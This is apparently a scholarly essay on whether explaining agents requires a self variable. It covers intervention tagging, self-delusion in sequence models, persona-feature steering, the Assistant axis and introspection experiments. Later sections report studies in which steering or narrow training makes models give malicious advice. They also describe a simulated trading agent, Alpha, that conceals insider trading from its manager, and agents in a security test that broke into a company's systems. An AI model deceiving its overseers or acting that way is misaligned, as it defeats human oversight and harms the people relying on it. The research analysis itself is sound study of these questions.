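This gives the system a cause that someone could set independently. But the list can change without any change in x, so the lower level doesn't determine it in the way that produced the original problem. It works more like the dial on a thermostat, a separate part of the system that affects the heater by ordinary causation. Ohmura and colleagues say physical systems can implement their model, so presumably something physical has to store the list. If we count that storage as part of the lower level, their substitution removes the list as well.

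Ohmura and colleagues' criticism of external models is partly fair, since the adaptation test doesn't identify what changes a decision rule. But the test relies on experiments, so it involves more than prediction from outside. Ohmura and colleagues report no experiments and acknowledge that it is unclear how anyone would intervene on such a list in a real brain. Experimenters can, however, directly alter the internal states of AI systems.

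Even if the proposal succeeds, the "I" in it is a law that determines how one variable changes over time. A modeller could represent that law as a node, as we did for Ada's decision rule, and the node would be a mechanism variable.

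## Must a system represent itself as the source of its actions?

A modeller can predict what an actor will do without including the actor in the causal graph, but the actor itself may need to represent its own role. A robot that learns from experience causes some events and only observes others, and it will draw wrong conclusions if it confuses the two. As Ortega argues in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, ordinary Bayesian updating can't distinguish them, because it revises beliefs according to how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence, regardless of who produced it.

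### A low reading, seen or set

Take the robot that couldn't tell by watching whether the weather drives the barometer or the barometer drives the weather, and suppose it gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. As before, whichever variable comes first is a fair coin toss, and the other matches it with probability 3/4, low with rain and high with dry weather. (Ortega's weather labels are the other way round, but his numbers are the same.)

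If the robot sees a low reading and then dry weather, it stays at 1/2, because this combination has probability 1/8 under either hypothesis.

Now the robot pushes the needle down and then sees dry weather. If the weather drives the barometer, the push doesn't affect the weather, so dry weather had probability 1/2. If the barometer drives the weather, dry weather had probability only 1/4. The first hypothesis now has probability

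(1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 2/3

Rain would have lowered the probability to 2/5. If the robot repeats the experiment ten times and five of the days are dry, the probability rises to about 0.81. A robot that recorded its own pushes as readings it had merely observed would stay at 1/2, even with the same ten days of data.

No single causal graph can represent this problem, because the robot is trying to learn which way the arrow points. Ortega uses a probability tree instead. The tree branches first into the two hypotheses, then into the values of the weather and the reading, in an order that depends on the hypothesis. To represent the push, the robot finds every point where the tree divides into "low" and "high" and gives "low" a probability of 1. It then updates as usual.

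Ortega justifies this rule by noting that the robot can't see the weather. In the half of the tree where the weather comes first, the odds of a low reading depend on whether it is raining. The robot couldn't choose with those odds without seeing the weather, so its choice can't carry information about the weather.

### Whose push was it?

According to Ortega, interventions tag the events that a subject attributes to herself. He compares interventions to antibodies, which maintain the body's boundary by marking foreign material. He thinks that without such tags, the subject would experience her life as a "film with no recognizable protagonist".

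Ortega leaves open how the subject knows which events to tag as her own actions, but he suggests that she may have to learn the criterion as a further hypothesis. She could then be certain that an event was her own action only if she had no rival explanation for it. Tagging also replaces the earlier probabilities. Before the push, the robot gave "low" and "high" a probability of 1/2 each. Afterwards it gives them 1 and 0, and it can't recover the old values from the new ones. The reading is now independent of the weather, but the robot can't tell from its current probabilities whether a push made it independent or it always was.

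He also asks whether a subject gains anything by distinguishing herself from the world. The robot can learn which way the arrow runs from its own pushes, but it could also learn this from someone else's. Suppose the robot has learned that the weather drives the barometer, and someone then pushes the needle down. In the last two cases below, the push happens with probability 3/4 on rainy days and 1/4 on dry ones.

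| Who pushes the needle | Does the push depend on the weather? | Probability of rain after the push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot, at random | No | 1/2 |
| A neighbour in a room without windows | No | 1/2 |
| The robot, because damp makes its arm twitch | Yes | 3/4 |
| A neighbour who mostly pushes it when it rains | Yes | 3/4 |

The probability depends only on the second column. The robot needs to know whether the push was independent of the weather, much as Woodward's conditions on an intervention require. The thought "I did it" is a useful clue to this, because a robot usually knows what its decisions depend on, but the clue can mislead it, as the example of the twitching arm shows.

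### A prize, a frog and five levers

The same confusion can arise when engineers train a system to predict an expert's actions and then let it act on its predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies this in sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it, as language models do.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Whichever box the expert opens, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is right.

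Then the model has to open a box itself. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, picks box 1 at random and adds this choice to its record. In every recording where someone opened box 1, the prize was there, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty. It would have done the same for box 2, but the correct probability is 1/2 in both cases. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

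The cure is to treat the action as an intervention. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the chosen box and o what is inside, and let ∝ mean "is proportional to". If the model conditions on its action, it calculates

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

If it intervenes, it calculates

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The missing factor is the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. Without this factor, the model can learn about θ from the box's contents, but not from its own choice to open the box.

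The delusion can grow over several rounds. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, the best of five levers pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model that doesn't know which lever is best tries lever 3 and wins nothing. Its probability that lever 3 is the best should fall from 1/5 to 1/13, but a model that conditions on its own pull raises it to 1/3. Each pull multiplies the odds of lever 3 against any other lever by 6, and a failure divides them by 3, so the odds double every time lever 3 fails to pay.

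Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. The conditioning model settled on a wrong lever in two of its three runs, while the intervening model was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three. Six runs alone are weak evidence, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

The error requires a hidden common cause of the expert's choice and the outcome. If the model's input includes the prize's location, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The difference is also negligible when the observations contain enough information to identify the task.

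A system can avoid the error without a concept of itself. In the training method that Ortega and colleagues propose, an agent has one function for updating its memory after an action and another for after an observation. During training, the agent chooses an action, and the expert then reveals what it would have done. The agent's score depends on how much probability it gave to the expert's choice. Recordings of the expert aren't enough, because a recording can't continue once the agent departs from it. Actions and observations are distinguished by which function runs, so the memory doesn't need an entry for the agent.

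Control engineers leave the controller out of the model. They treat each action as selecting a probability distribution for what happens next, which gives the correct formula. On one hypothesis about brains, the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of each command, so that the brain doesn't mistake the effects of its own movements for outside events. This might be why people can't tickle themselves.

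### Language models that read their own words

For a language model in conversation, the user's words are observations and its own words are actions. Ortega and colleagues say the model should in effect treat a word and its intervened version as two different symbols. With three items that can each take two values, this increases the number of possible histories from 8 to 64. They argue that without this distinction, a model will delude itself. They imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and repeats this guess even after a customer has corrected it twice.

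Experiments in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) show how much language-model agents rely on what they have written. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, worked on tasks in which moving a locked log file breaks a rule. Researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked. The model wrote its reasoning for each history, and the researchers swapped the two texts. The model's next move followed the reasoning even when the reasoning disagreed with the history. Editing only the explicit statements about the lock changed the move in just one pair, so the move seems to depend on the rest of the reasoning too.

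*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents in a small grid world. Editing the reasoning text strongly redirected the agent's preferred actions, while editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive the agent would be had much less effect. As the agent reasoned, its preferences sharpened, but the beliefs about the grid that researchers could decode from it became less precise.

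An agent that becomes more certain about what to do without gaining information might be deluding itself, or it might be working out how to act on information it already had. It is also often sensible for a model to trust its own reasoning, since it wrote that reasoning after reading the history. These experiments therefore don't test for self-delusion. A direct test would have the model guess something it has no evidence about, then measure whether writing the guess down makes it more confident in the guess. Researchers could compare this with the effect of the same sentence in a user's message, where it may be real evidence.

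An agent can also act competently without recognising itself. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that ran in the folder containing its own program. It could identify the file with its own prompt template, but seemingly didn't realise that the source code was its own. It still solved the tasks it was given or chose for itself, though it sometimes failed to record a finished task and then set itself the same one in the next run. It generated the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to store each one with the action and outcome. These are informal observations of a single system, but they suggest that a record of finished work can matter more to an agent's performance than knowing that it did the work itself.

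### A tag that the learner finds for itself

Ortega adds interventions to probability theory as a special operation. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) argue in *Why is anything conscious?* that a learner doesn't need to start with this operation, because it can learn an ordinary variable that serves the same purpose.

In their example, Bob has seen Alice wear a raincoat only when it rains, and has seen rain only when she wears it. For him, P(rain | raincoat) = 1. If he then forces her into the raincoat at gunpoint, he shouldn't expect rain. Instead of using the do-operator, Bob can add a variable for his own action, which gives

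P(rain | raincoat, Bob forced her) = P(rain)

This is like a regime indicator, except that it belongs to the learner's own model of the world.

To explain where the variable comes from, Bennett and colleagues start with a finite vocabulary of conditions that a body can register. A statement is a set of these conditions. For the robot, some statements might look like this:

| Event | Happens by itself | The robot does it |
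| --- | --- | --- |
| The needle goes down | Needle low | Needle low, arm pressing, command sent |
| The window closes | Window shut | Window shut, arm pulling, command sent |

Anything in the right-hand column that is missing from the middle one could serve as a tag. "Command sent" works for both the needle and the window, but "arm pressing" works only for the needle. Bennett and colleagues assume a learner that chooses the weakest adequate rule, meaning the one compatible with the most further possibilities. They prove that such a learner ends up with a tag containing nothing superfluous. Adding "arm pressing" to "command sent", for instance, would only make the tag less general.

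Bennett and colleagues call the weakest tag that separates a learner's own interventions from matching observations a "first-order self". In animals, they identify it with reafference, the ability to tell sensations an animal causes from those that come from outside, which researchers have observed in mammals and insects. The same kind of learning can produce tags for others. If someone called Larry puts the raincoat on Alice, Bob needs a tag for Larry too. On their account, passive observation means witnessing an intervention by something else, so the learner always has to work out who or what intervened.

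The argument requires that the learner's vocabulary contain something that distinguishes acting from seeing, and that the learner benefit from making the distinction. If a robot registers only "needle low", no learning rule can produce the tag. Bennett and colleagues also assume that natural selection has made some states good or bad for the learner, and that the learner prefers weak rules. They argue that this preference lets it learn from the least experience, but a particular animal or program may learn in some other way.

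Another difficulty is that their result compares interventions with matched observations, and the learner seems to need the tag to tell them apart. Presumably it tries different distinctions and keeps those that improve its results. That would answer Ortega's question about what to tag: whatever helps. But in the barometer example, what helps is knowing whether a push was independent of the weather. A robot with a twitching arm would do better with a tag that left out its twitches, even though they are its own movements.

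Ortega and Bennett disagree less than it first appears. Both think a learner may have to treat its acts and its observations differently. Bennett and colleagues argue that if an organism can do better by treating them differently, some internal variable must encode the difference. This argument is convincing, but its requirement is easy to meet, because whatever selects between the two memory functions in Ortega and colleagues' agent would count as such a variable.

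### What a capable agent has to model

If competent action required self-representation, we might expect it to appear in proofs about what competent agents must have learned. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the choices of an agent that adapts well to a large set of changes in its environment.

For example, suppose carrying her umbrella is 1 unit of trouble for Ada, getting wet is 12, and wind makes the umbrella useless on 1/3 of rainy days. An observer can make it rain with any probability p and tells Ada what p is. She expects 1 + 12 × p/3 units of trouble if she takes the umbrella and 12p if she leaves it, so she should take it only if p is above 1/8. If the observer knows how much she minds carrying the umbrella and getting wet, but nothing about the wind, they can calculate the 1/3 from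 the value of p at which she switches.

The reconstructed model includes variables that affect how well things turn out for the agent, such as the rain and the wind, but it doesn't include Ada herself. However, the theorem applies only to decisions that don't influence the environment, and it doesn't consider changes to the decision itself. Ada's umbrella doesn't influence the weather, so she never has to ask whether she caused the weather she sees.

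Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow actions that change the environment. Their agent receives goals with up to n steps and must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that its choices determine an estimate of P, the probability of moving to a given next state after a given action in a given state. The error is at most

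√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.75, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.065.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals. For example, the mouse on the ice ends up where it chose with probability 0.75. If it must try to go right from the middle square 100 times, it can choose the goal of ending up on the right at most r times or the goal of ending up there more than r times. A mouse that chooses perfectly will switch from the second goal to the first when r reaches 75, the median number of successes. The observer can infer from the switch that P is about 0.75. The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next state, because they can choose perfectly without revealing anything about P.

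The world model in this theorem gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and an action. The action is an input, as in control engineering, and no variable records who performs it, so a second mouse on the same ice could use the same model. Some of the states may still describe the agent. Richens and colleagues mention a robot cleaner that has to reach its charging station, which would require it to model its own location. But it could represent that location as it represents a chair's, without representing itself as what moves the robot.

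Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the full state of its environment, so no hidden common cause can produce a self-delusion. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption and allows agents that choose at random. Hidden causes can then mislead an agent about what its own actions show, and an agent that performs well must somehow avoid being misled too often. The model an observer can reconstruct from the agent's behaviour is still a model of the environment.

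These theorems neither require a self variable nor rule one out. They establish a minimum that a capable agent must have learned, and Richens and colleagues say that their result doesn't show how the agent uses its model. An agent might contain a detailed representation of itself that these methods would never reveal.

### Is a tag a self?

A tag can be a variable with real effects. Suppose the robot knows that the weather drives the barometer, and an engineer switches off the tag just after the robot has pushed the needle down. The robot now treats the low reading as something it merely saw, so its probability of rain rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The push and the robot's decision rule are otherwise unchanged. Predicting what the robot will believe when its tagging fails therefore requires a variable for the tag.

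It is harder to say what the tag represents, but an engineer could find out by observing when it switches on. If it switches on for the neighbour in the windowless room as well as for the robot's own random pushes, but not for the twitch, it represents independence from the weather. If it switches on for everything the robot's body does, including the twitch, it represents ownership. Only the second kind of tag is a self variable, and a minimal one, since it marks single events as the robot's without representing anything else about the robot. The barometer and box examples show a need only for the first kind.

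Bennett and colleagues describe richer selves that build on the tag, starting with a "second-order self", a learner's model of how someone else models it. In their simplest example, a speaker has to send one bit to a listener who may reverse everything it hears. Without knowing how the listener decodes, the speaker succeeds at most half the time, but it always succeeds if it can first send a test signal and watch the response. Bennett and colleagues call the variable that records the test result the smallest possible second-order self. But its values, "the listener decodes literally" and "the listener reverses the bit", describe the listener, so a speaker could use it without representing itself.

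They also argue that there is something it is like to be an organism with a first-order self. The usefulness of a tag doesn't establish that conclusion, which relies on their wider theory of how living things come to value some states over others. A program that keeps separate memory functions for actions and observations has what the barometer problem requires, but few people would call it conscious for that reason.

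A fuller self-representation would have to connect many tagged events to one continuing thing that can also have a location, a past and plans. This could help a robot that makes promises or has to explain last week's mistakes. The robot at the barometer doesn't need it, because it can learn the direction of causation without representing that the same robot pushed the needle yesterday and today.

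## Does explaining a language model's behaviour need a self variable?

Today's language models may represent themselves, even though the robot at the barometer doesn't need to. Their developers train them to speak as a particular assistant, and researchers can now alter the internal states associated with this training. If one of these states represents the model itself and affects its behaviour, an explanation that omits the state will make some wrong predictions.

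### How much runs through the self?

The case for a self variable needs three findings:

- Some internal state represents the system or its character.
- The system's behaviour changes when someone sets that state.
- A prompt or a course of training changes behaviour at least partly by changing that state.

The third finding requires a mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Let B(p, s) be the probability of some behaviour when the prompt is p and the self state is s, and let S(p) be the value the self state takes on its own under prompt p. Replacing an old prompt with a new one has the total effect

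B(new, S(new)) − B(old, S(old))

The part that runs through the self state is

B(new, S(new)) − B(new, S(old))

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Prompt | Self state | Probability of the behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | As the old prompt leaves it | 0.2 |
| New | As the new prompt leaves it | 0.8 |
| New | Held at its old value | 0.7 |
| Old | Set to its new value | 0.5 |

The new prompt raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8. If an experimenter holds the self state at its old value, the probability still rises to 0.7, so the self state accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.6 increase. A modeller who didn't know about the self state could therefore explain most of the prompt's effect.

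In the last row, setting the state while keeping the prompt fixed raises the probability by 0.3, three times the effect that passes through the state when the prompt changes. Many experiments on language models set a state in this way, which makes it easy to overrate the state. They show that it *can* change behaviour, but not how much it matters without intervention.

What the state represents also matters. A character variable, unlike a self variable, stands for a kind of speaker. A model needs character variables just to write good dialogue for a villain. A style variable stands for a manner of writing, such as sarcasm, that many characters share.

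### Villains and sarcasm

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look in these for patterns, called directions, that grow stronger when the text has a certain property. They can then "steer" the model by adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model writes.

Steering has helped to explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o by training the model further on bad advice in a single field (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

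Wang and colleagues split the model's activations into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training and steered the original model with each one. The most effective feature responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they call it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it in the badly trained versions suppressed such answers.

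Several of the other effective features respond to sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. Character and style can therefore affect behaviour differently, though the two are hard to separate, since the strongest sarcasm features also respond to instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant.

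In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four smaller models with public weights. They trained each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained a second copy on good advice in the same field. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while the copies trained on good advice did so less than 1% of the time.

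Vetter and colleagues then steered well-behaved models with about 30 promising features each. Only a fifth of these features caused misalignment, but some had large effects. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature that responds to attempts to turn the assistant "evil" led to misaligned answers 62% of the time. As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 features picked at random from the same list of features that training had changed most. At their best settings, the random features produced misaligned answers on average at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen ones.

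Steering in the other direction gives some evidence about whether a feature mediates the effect of training. When Vetter and colleagues subtracted a feature for megalomaniacal declarations from the badly trained versions of Gemma 2, misaligned answers fell from between 17% and 28% to about 1%. This resembles the third row of the table, with training in place of the prompt. If the subtraction had returned the feature to exactly its old value, almost the whole effect of training would run through it. But steering subtracts a chosen amount, which may push the feature below its old value and block misbehaviour that arose in some other way. The features that were most effective at causing misalignment also weren't always the ones whose subtraction removed it.

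Both groups found character variables, and neither result requires the model to represent the villain as itself. But one experiment by Vetter and colleagues hints at a link with the model's own role. They searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Further training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Unlike the stories, the answers are written in the assistant's place, so they show how the assistant behaves. If that difference explains the result, training has to connect the character to the role in which the model speaks. But the phrasing of model-written text might explain it instead, and Vetter and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

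### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the character that developers want their models to play. Earlier work on "persona vectors" had found directions for single traits and shown that training can push a model along them. To compare whole characters, Lu and colleagues had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and averaged the activations over up to 1,200 answers per role.

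In all three models, roles differed mainly in how fantastical or sober they were, with bards and ghosts towards one end and consultants and reviewers towards the other. The default Assistant was almost at the sober end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activations and the average for the other roles.

Steering along this axis changes how the models describe themselves. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name. It normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model, but when they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

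This axis seems to start out distinguishing kinds of people in human writing, although it looks like a self variable. A base model has learned to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the Assistant end of the axis, the models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often about a religious purpose. Later training adds associations such as being an AI.

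A model's position on the axis also doesn't persist as a lasting self-image would. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant when they helped with code, but drifted away when users talked about emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on this message than on its previous position.

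They also tried activation capping, which comes closer to a mediation analysis because it sets a floor for the model's position on the axis. With a floor of 5, the method raises a position of 3 to 5 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. The floor lies near the Assistant's usual position, so a prompt can't move the model far from it.

Without capping, prompts that told the models to play harmful characters produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ability tests. Suppose such a prompt raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 80%, and capping brought it down to 32%. The position on the axis would then account for about 48 percentage points of the 78-point increase.

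This is good evidence that a character variable belongs in the explanation. It is weaker evidence for a self variable, because the axis combines being the Assistant with being harmless, and capping doesn't separate the two. The axis doesn't fully identify the character either. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model gives more harmful answers when it plays the demon.

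### Planted concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can report on their own activations, which is closer to self-knowledge. To find the activation pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations when someone asked about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

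At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the word. In 100 trials without a planted concept, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect one. Planting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreeing doesn't explain the result.

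Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes.
- This dependence doesn't run through the model's own earlier words.
- The model has registered that it is in that state, and isn't just turning an impulse to say "bread" into words.

The fourth condition comes closest to requiring a self variable, and Lindsey says that his experiments support it only indirectly.

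*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 27B detects a planted concept. Some features late in the network keep the answer at "no" by default. A planted concept activates earlier features, which switch these late ones off. The mechanism responds to unusual activations much as a smoke alarm responds to smoke in its own house, which the alarm does without representing whose house it is.

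Training strongly affects whether a model can detect a planted thought. The base version of Gemma reported one about 40% of the time, whether or not it was there. In OLMo, a model whose developers published every training stage, the ability to detect planted thoughts appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training can also hide this ability. Removing the direction behind Gemma's refusals raised detection from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7%. A model may therefore contain information about a planted thought even when it doesn't report one.

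The alarm works best when the model answers as the Assistant. It works less often, but without false alarms, when the experimenters remove the role labels or put the question to the "user" instead. When they turn the exchange into a story about an AI, the model starts making things up. The alarm responds to the system's own state and is not limited to the Assistant character, but nothing so far shows that it represents the system as a whole.

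### Who wrote this?

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenter inserts an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply. In the next turn, the model normally disowns the word as an accident. But if the experimenter also adds the concept of bread to the activations from before the word, the model accepts the word as intended.

Here, as in Wegner and Wheatley's experiment with the word "swan", a matching thought just before an outside event makes the event look like one's own act. The model wrongly claims a word that the experimenter wrote.

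The experimenter here sets a representation of bread, not of the model. The model may compare its earlier activations with the word and record the result as "mine" or "not mine". That record would be a minimal self variable, like the robot's ownership tag. The experiment shows that the earlier activations affect the answer, but not that the model has a separate record that could be set independently.

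Other researchers have tried to set the answer directly. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) describes a direction that changes whether the model claims to have written a text. In ordinary use, however, the direction's strength correlated only weakly with the model's claims (0.11 for its own texts and −0.13 for other people's). Squaring these figures shows that the direction accounts for only 1% to 2% of the variation. As in the invented example, setting a state can have a large effect even if the state explains little when nobody intervenes.

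*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports an even stronger effect. Without steering, a model gave a probability of about 0.85 to having written its own summaries and 0.16 to having written human ones. Strong steering in one direction raised both probabilities to about 0.99, and strong steering in the other lowered both to about 0.05, so in either case the model could no longer distinguish its own summaries from human ones.

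The researchers had derived this direction from the model's uncertainty about the next word, so it may represent how predictable the text is rather than who wrote it. Predictability would be a useful clue to authorship if a model predicts its own writing better than writing by others. Explaining why the model claims to have written a text may require including this direction, but that alone doesn't make it a self variable.

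### The actor and the part

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we understand chatbots as playing roles. On this view, the "I" in a chatbot's replies belongs to a character, as the "I" of a novel belongs to its narrator. The model needs to represent the character, but this doesn't imply that the model represents itself.

This fits most of the results on personas. The toxic persona feature responds to villains in ordinary text, and the Assistant axis exists in models not yet trained to be assistants. Wang and colleagues also studied o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. After training that rewarded insecure code, a version without safety training sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" instead, so it had apparently switched roles.

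One could object that a language model may represent itself separately from the roles it plays, as an actor does. When Lu and colleagues asked models to be lawyers or economists, the models often kept the two identities apart, explaining that they were language models that could help with legal questions. But steering them away from the Assistant removed the language-model identity along with the rest of the Assistant's behaviour. If the models had a separate representation of themselves, we might expect it to survive the steering. Its absence from their answers doesn't prove that they lack one, since a model may represent things it doesn't say.

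### Who supplied the objective?

Another rival explanation is that the goals people attribute to the model come from the prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues this for cases in which a model seems to lie. Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, ran the experiments on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B and published the results as a preprint in September 2026.

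The first experiment tests whether a hidden choice exists before the model reports it. The prompt lists ten options and tells the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". After that reply, every run has the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run can contain a choice that another lacks. But when Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten.

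The models could keep a secret choice once there was one. When the prompt said that the secret choice was option 8, they gave this answer a probability of about 99.9%. After a model had named an option at random, it stuck to that option in about 99% of later branches, and its explanations matched whichever option had come up. The reason given in "I chose option 7 because..." can therefore be an imputed cause.

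Shkolnikov also separates what a model prefers from what it happens to write. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a random draw then usually picks one. When a model was asked about an equipment log, the draw sometimes picked the false answer even though the model had given the true one a higher probability. When the drawing rule allowed the false answer, about one answer in five was false. One therefore has to look at the probabilities before the draw to find out what a model prefers.

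The next experiments do this for a fictional trading system called Alpha. Alpha receives a secret tip about a merger and trades on it. Its manager, Amy, later asks whether it had inside information, so answering "no" would be a lie. When Amy didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when she did. The models' answers therefore depended on whether a lie could mislead anyone. The effect was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively worded ones.

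Shkolnikov accepts this as evidence of a deception-sensitive mechanism, but denies that it shows the objective is the model's own. Another experiment tested where the strategy came from. In one condition, the prompt told Alpha to protect its gains and explained that honesty would forfeit them. In another, it also told Alpha to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When Shkolnikov let the models reason first, and cut off the reasoning before it revealed the answer, the difference was still about 36 points in Gemma and 29 in Qwen.

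Much of the strategy therefore came from the prompt, at least in this case. Shkolnikov adds that even a strategy missing from the prompt could have come from the training data. He concludes that if outside sources can explain the behaviour, it is no evidence that the model has a further objective of its own.

### Goals that come from somewhere else

The conclusion depends on Shkolnikov's definition of agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. He compares this definition to Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for it. But Davidson's distinction is about whether a reason caused the action, not where the reason came from. If Ada wants to stay dry only because her mother brought her up to fear colds, that desire can still be what causes her to take the umbrella.

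Human aims also have outside causes, including genes, upbringing and other people's requests. If an objective belonged to a system only when nothing outside could explain it, people would have few or no objectives of their own. Shkolnikov counts bacteria and Venus flytraps as agents because persistent internal states and biological objectives organise their behaviour, but evolution gave them those objectives.

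Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define agency as acting rationally because of one's own beliefs and desires, in a way that lets others explain the action. They say that an action on behalf of someone else isn't fully autonomous, because it conforms to that person's mental states. This is plausible for a clerk who only carries out orders. But they describe some versions of the agent in their maze simulations as highly agentic, even though the modellers specify its preferences. So on their account, a system can have agency even if its preferences come from someone else.

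The argument also leaves out mediation. A prompt can cause an action by giving the model an objective, just as a weather report can cause Ada to take an umbrella by giving her a belief. A complete explanation that begins with the prompt may therefore still include an objective inside the model. Finding out whether it does requires experiments on the model's internal states, not just knowledge of who wrote the prompt.

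An objective's origin matters for some predictions. If an objective comes only from the prompt, it should disappear when someone deletes the prompt, while an objective from training should reappear in the next conversation. Shkolnikov considers this kind of test, but warns that carrying on without outside support isn't enough to show that a language model has an objective, because one without an objective would also keep producing text until it generated a stop signal.

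A goal's origin also matters when deciding who should answer for an action. In July 2026, AI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shkolnikov stresses that the test supplied the task and that the surrounding software kept the agents going. Levine says that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human. Shkolnikov and Levine both trace an agent's goal to something outside the agent, but this doesn't show that the goal had no effect once the agent had adopted it.

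### Frozen weights and a changing prompt

The adaptation test is another way to check whether an objective guides a model's behaviour, though it doesn't settle where the objective came from. For a language model with frozen weights, as for the mouse and the cheese, the result depends on how long a round lasts.

If each round is a whole conversation, with no memory of earlier ones, the model follows one fixed rule from prompts to replies, so it fails the test for the same reason AlphaGo's frozen network does. If each round is a single reply, the earlier text works like the mouse's memory of where the cheese was. The rule for the next reply can then change even though the weights don't, if the text contains some sign of the change.

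That the rule can change doesn't show that it changes in the right way. Shkolnikov's trading experiments provide some evidence, because they vary the effects of a lie. The results are mixed:

- **Who can be misled.** The models concealed less when Amy already knew the truth. This is the kind of change the test looks for, but it nearly vanished when the questions had negative wording.
- **What a lie earns.** Telling Alpha to maximise returns should increase concealment when concealment protects the gains and reduce it when concealment forfeits them. With positively worded questions, it increased concealment by 12 and 3 points respectively in Gemma, and by 9 and 4 in Qwen. The effect became smaller but never reversed.
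- **Whose score counts.** In one version, the prompt told the model that Alpha's gains were fictional and that its own performance had a separate score. When the two conflicted, preferences shifted towards the model's score by about 5 points in Gemma and 8 in Qwen. A system that cared only about this score would have switched completely.

The models may have appeared to fail the adaptation test in the second result because they didn't understand the payoffs, like the mouse that doesn't notice that the cheese has moved. In the conditions that result compares, they did poorly on questions that checked whether they had understood the payoffs. Shkolnikov treats the second and third results as exploratory.

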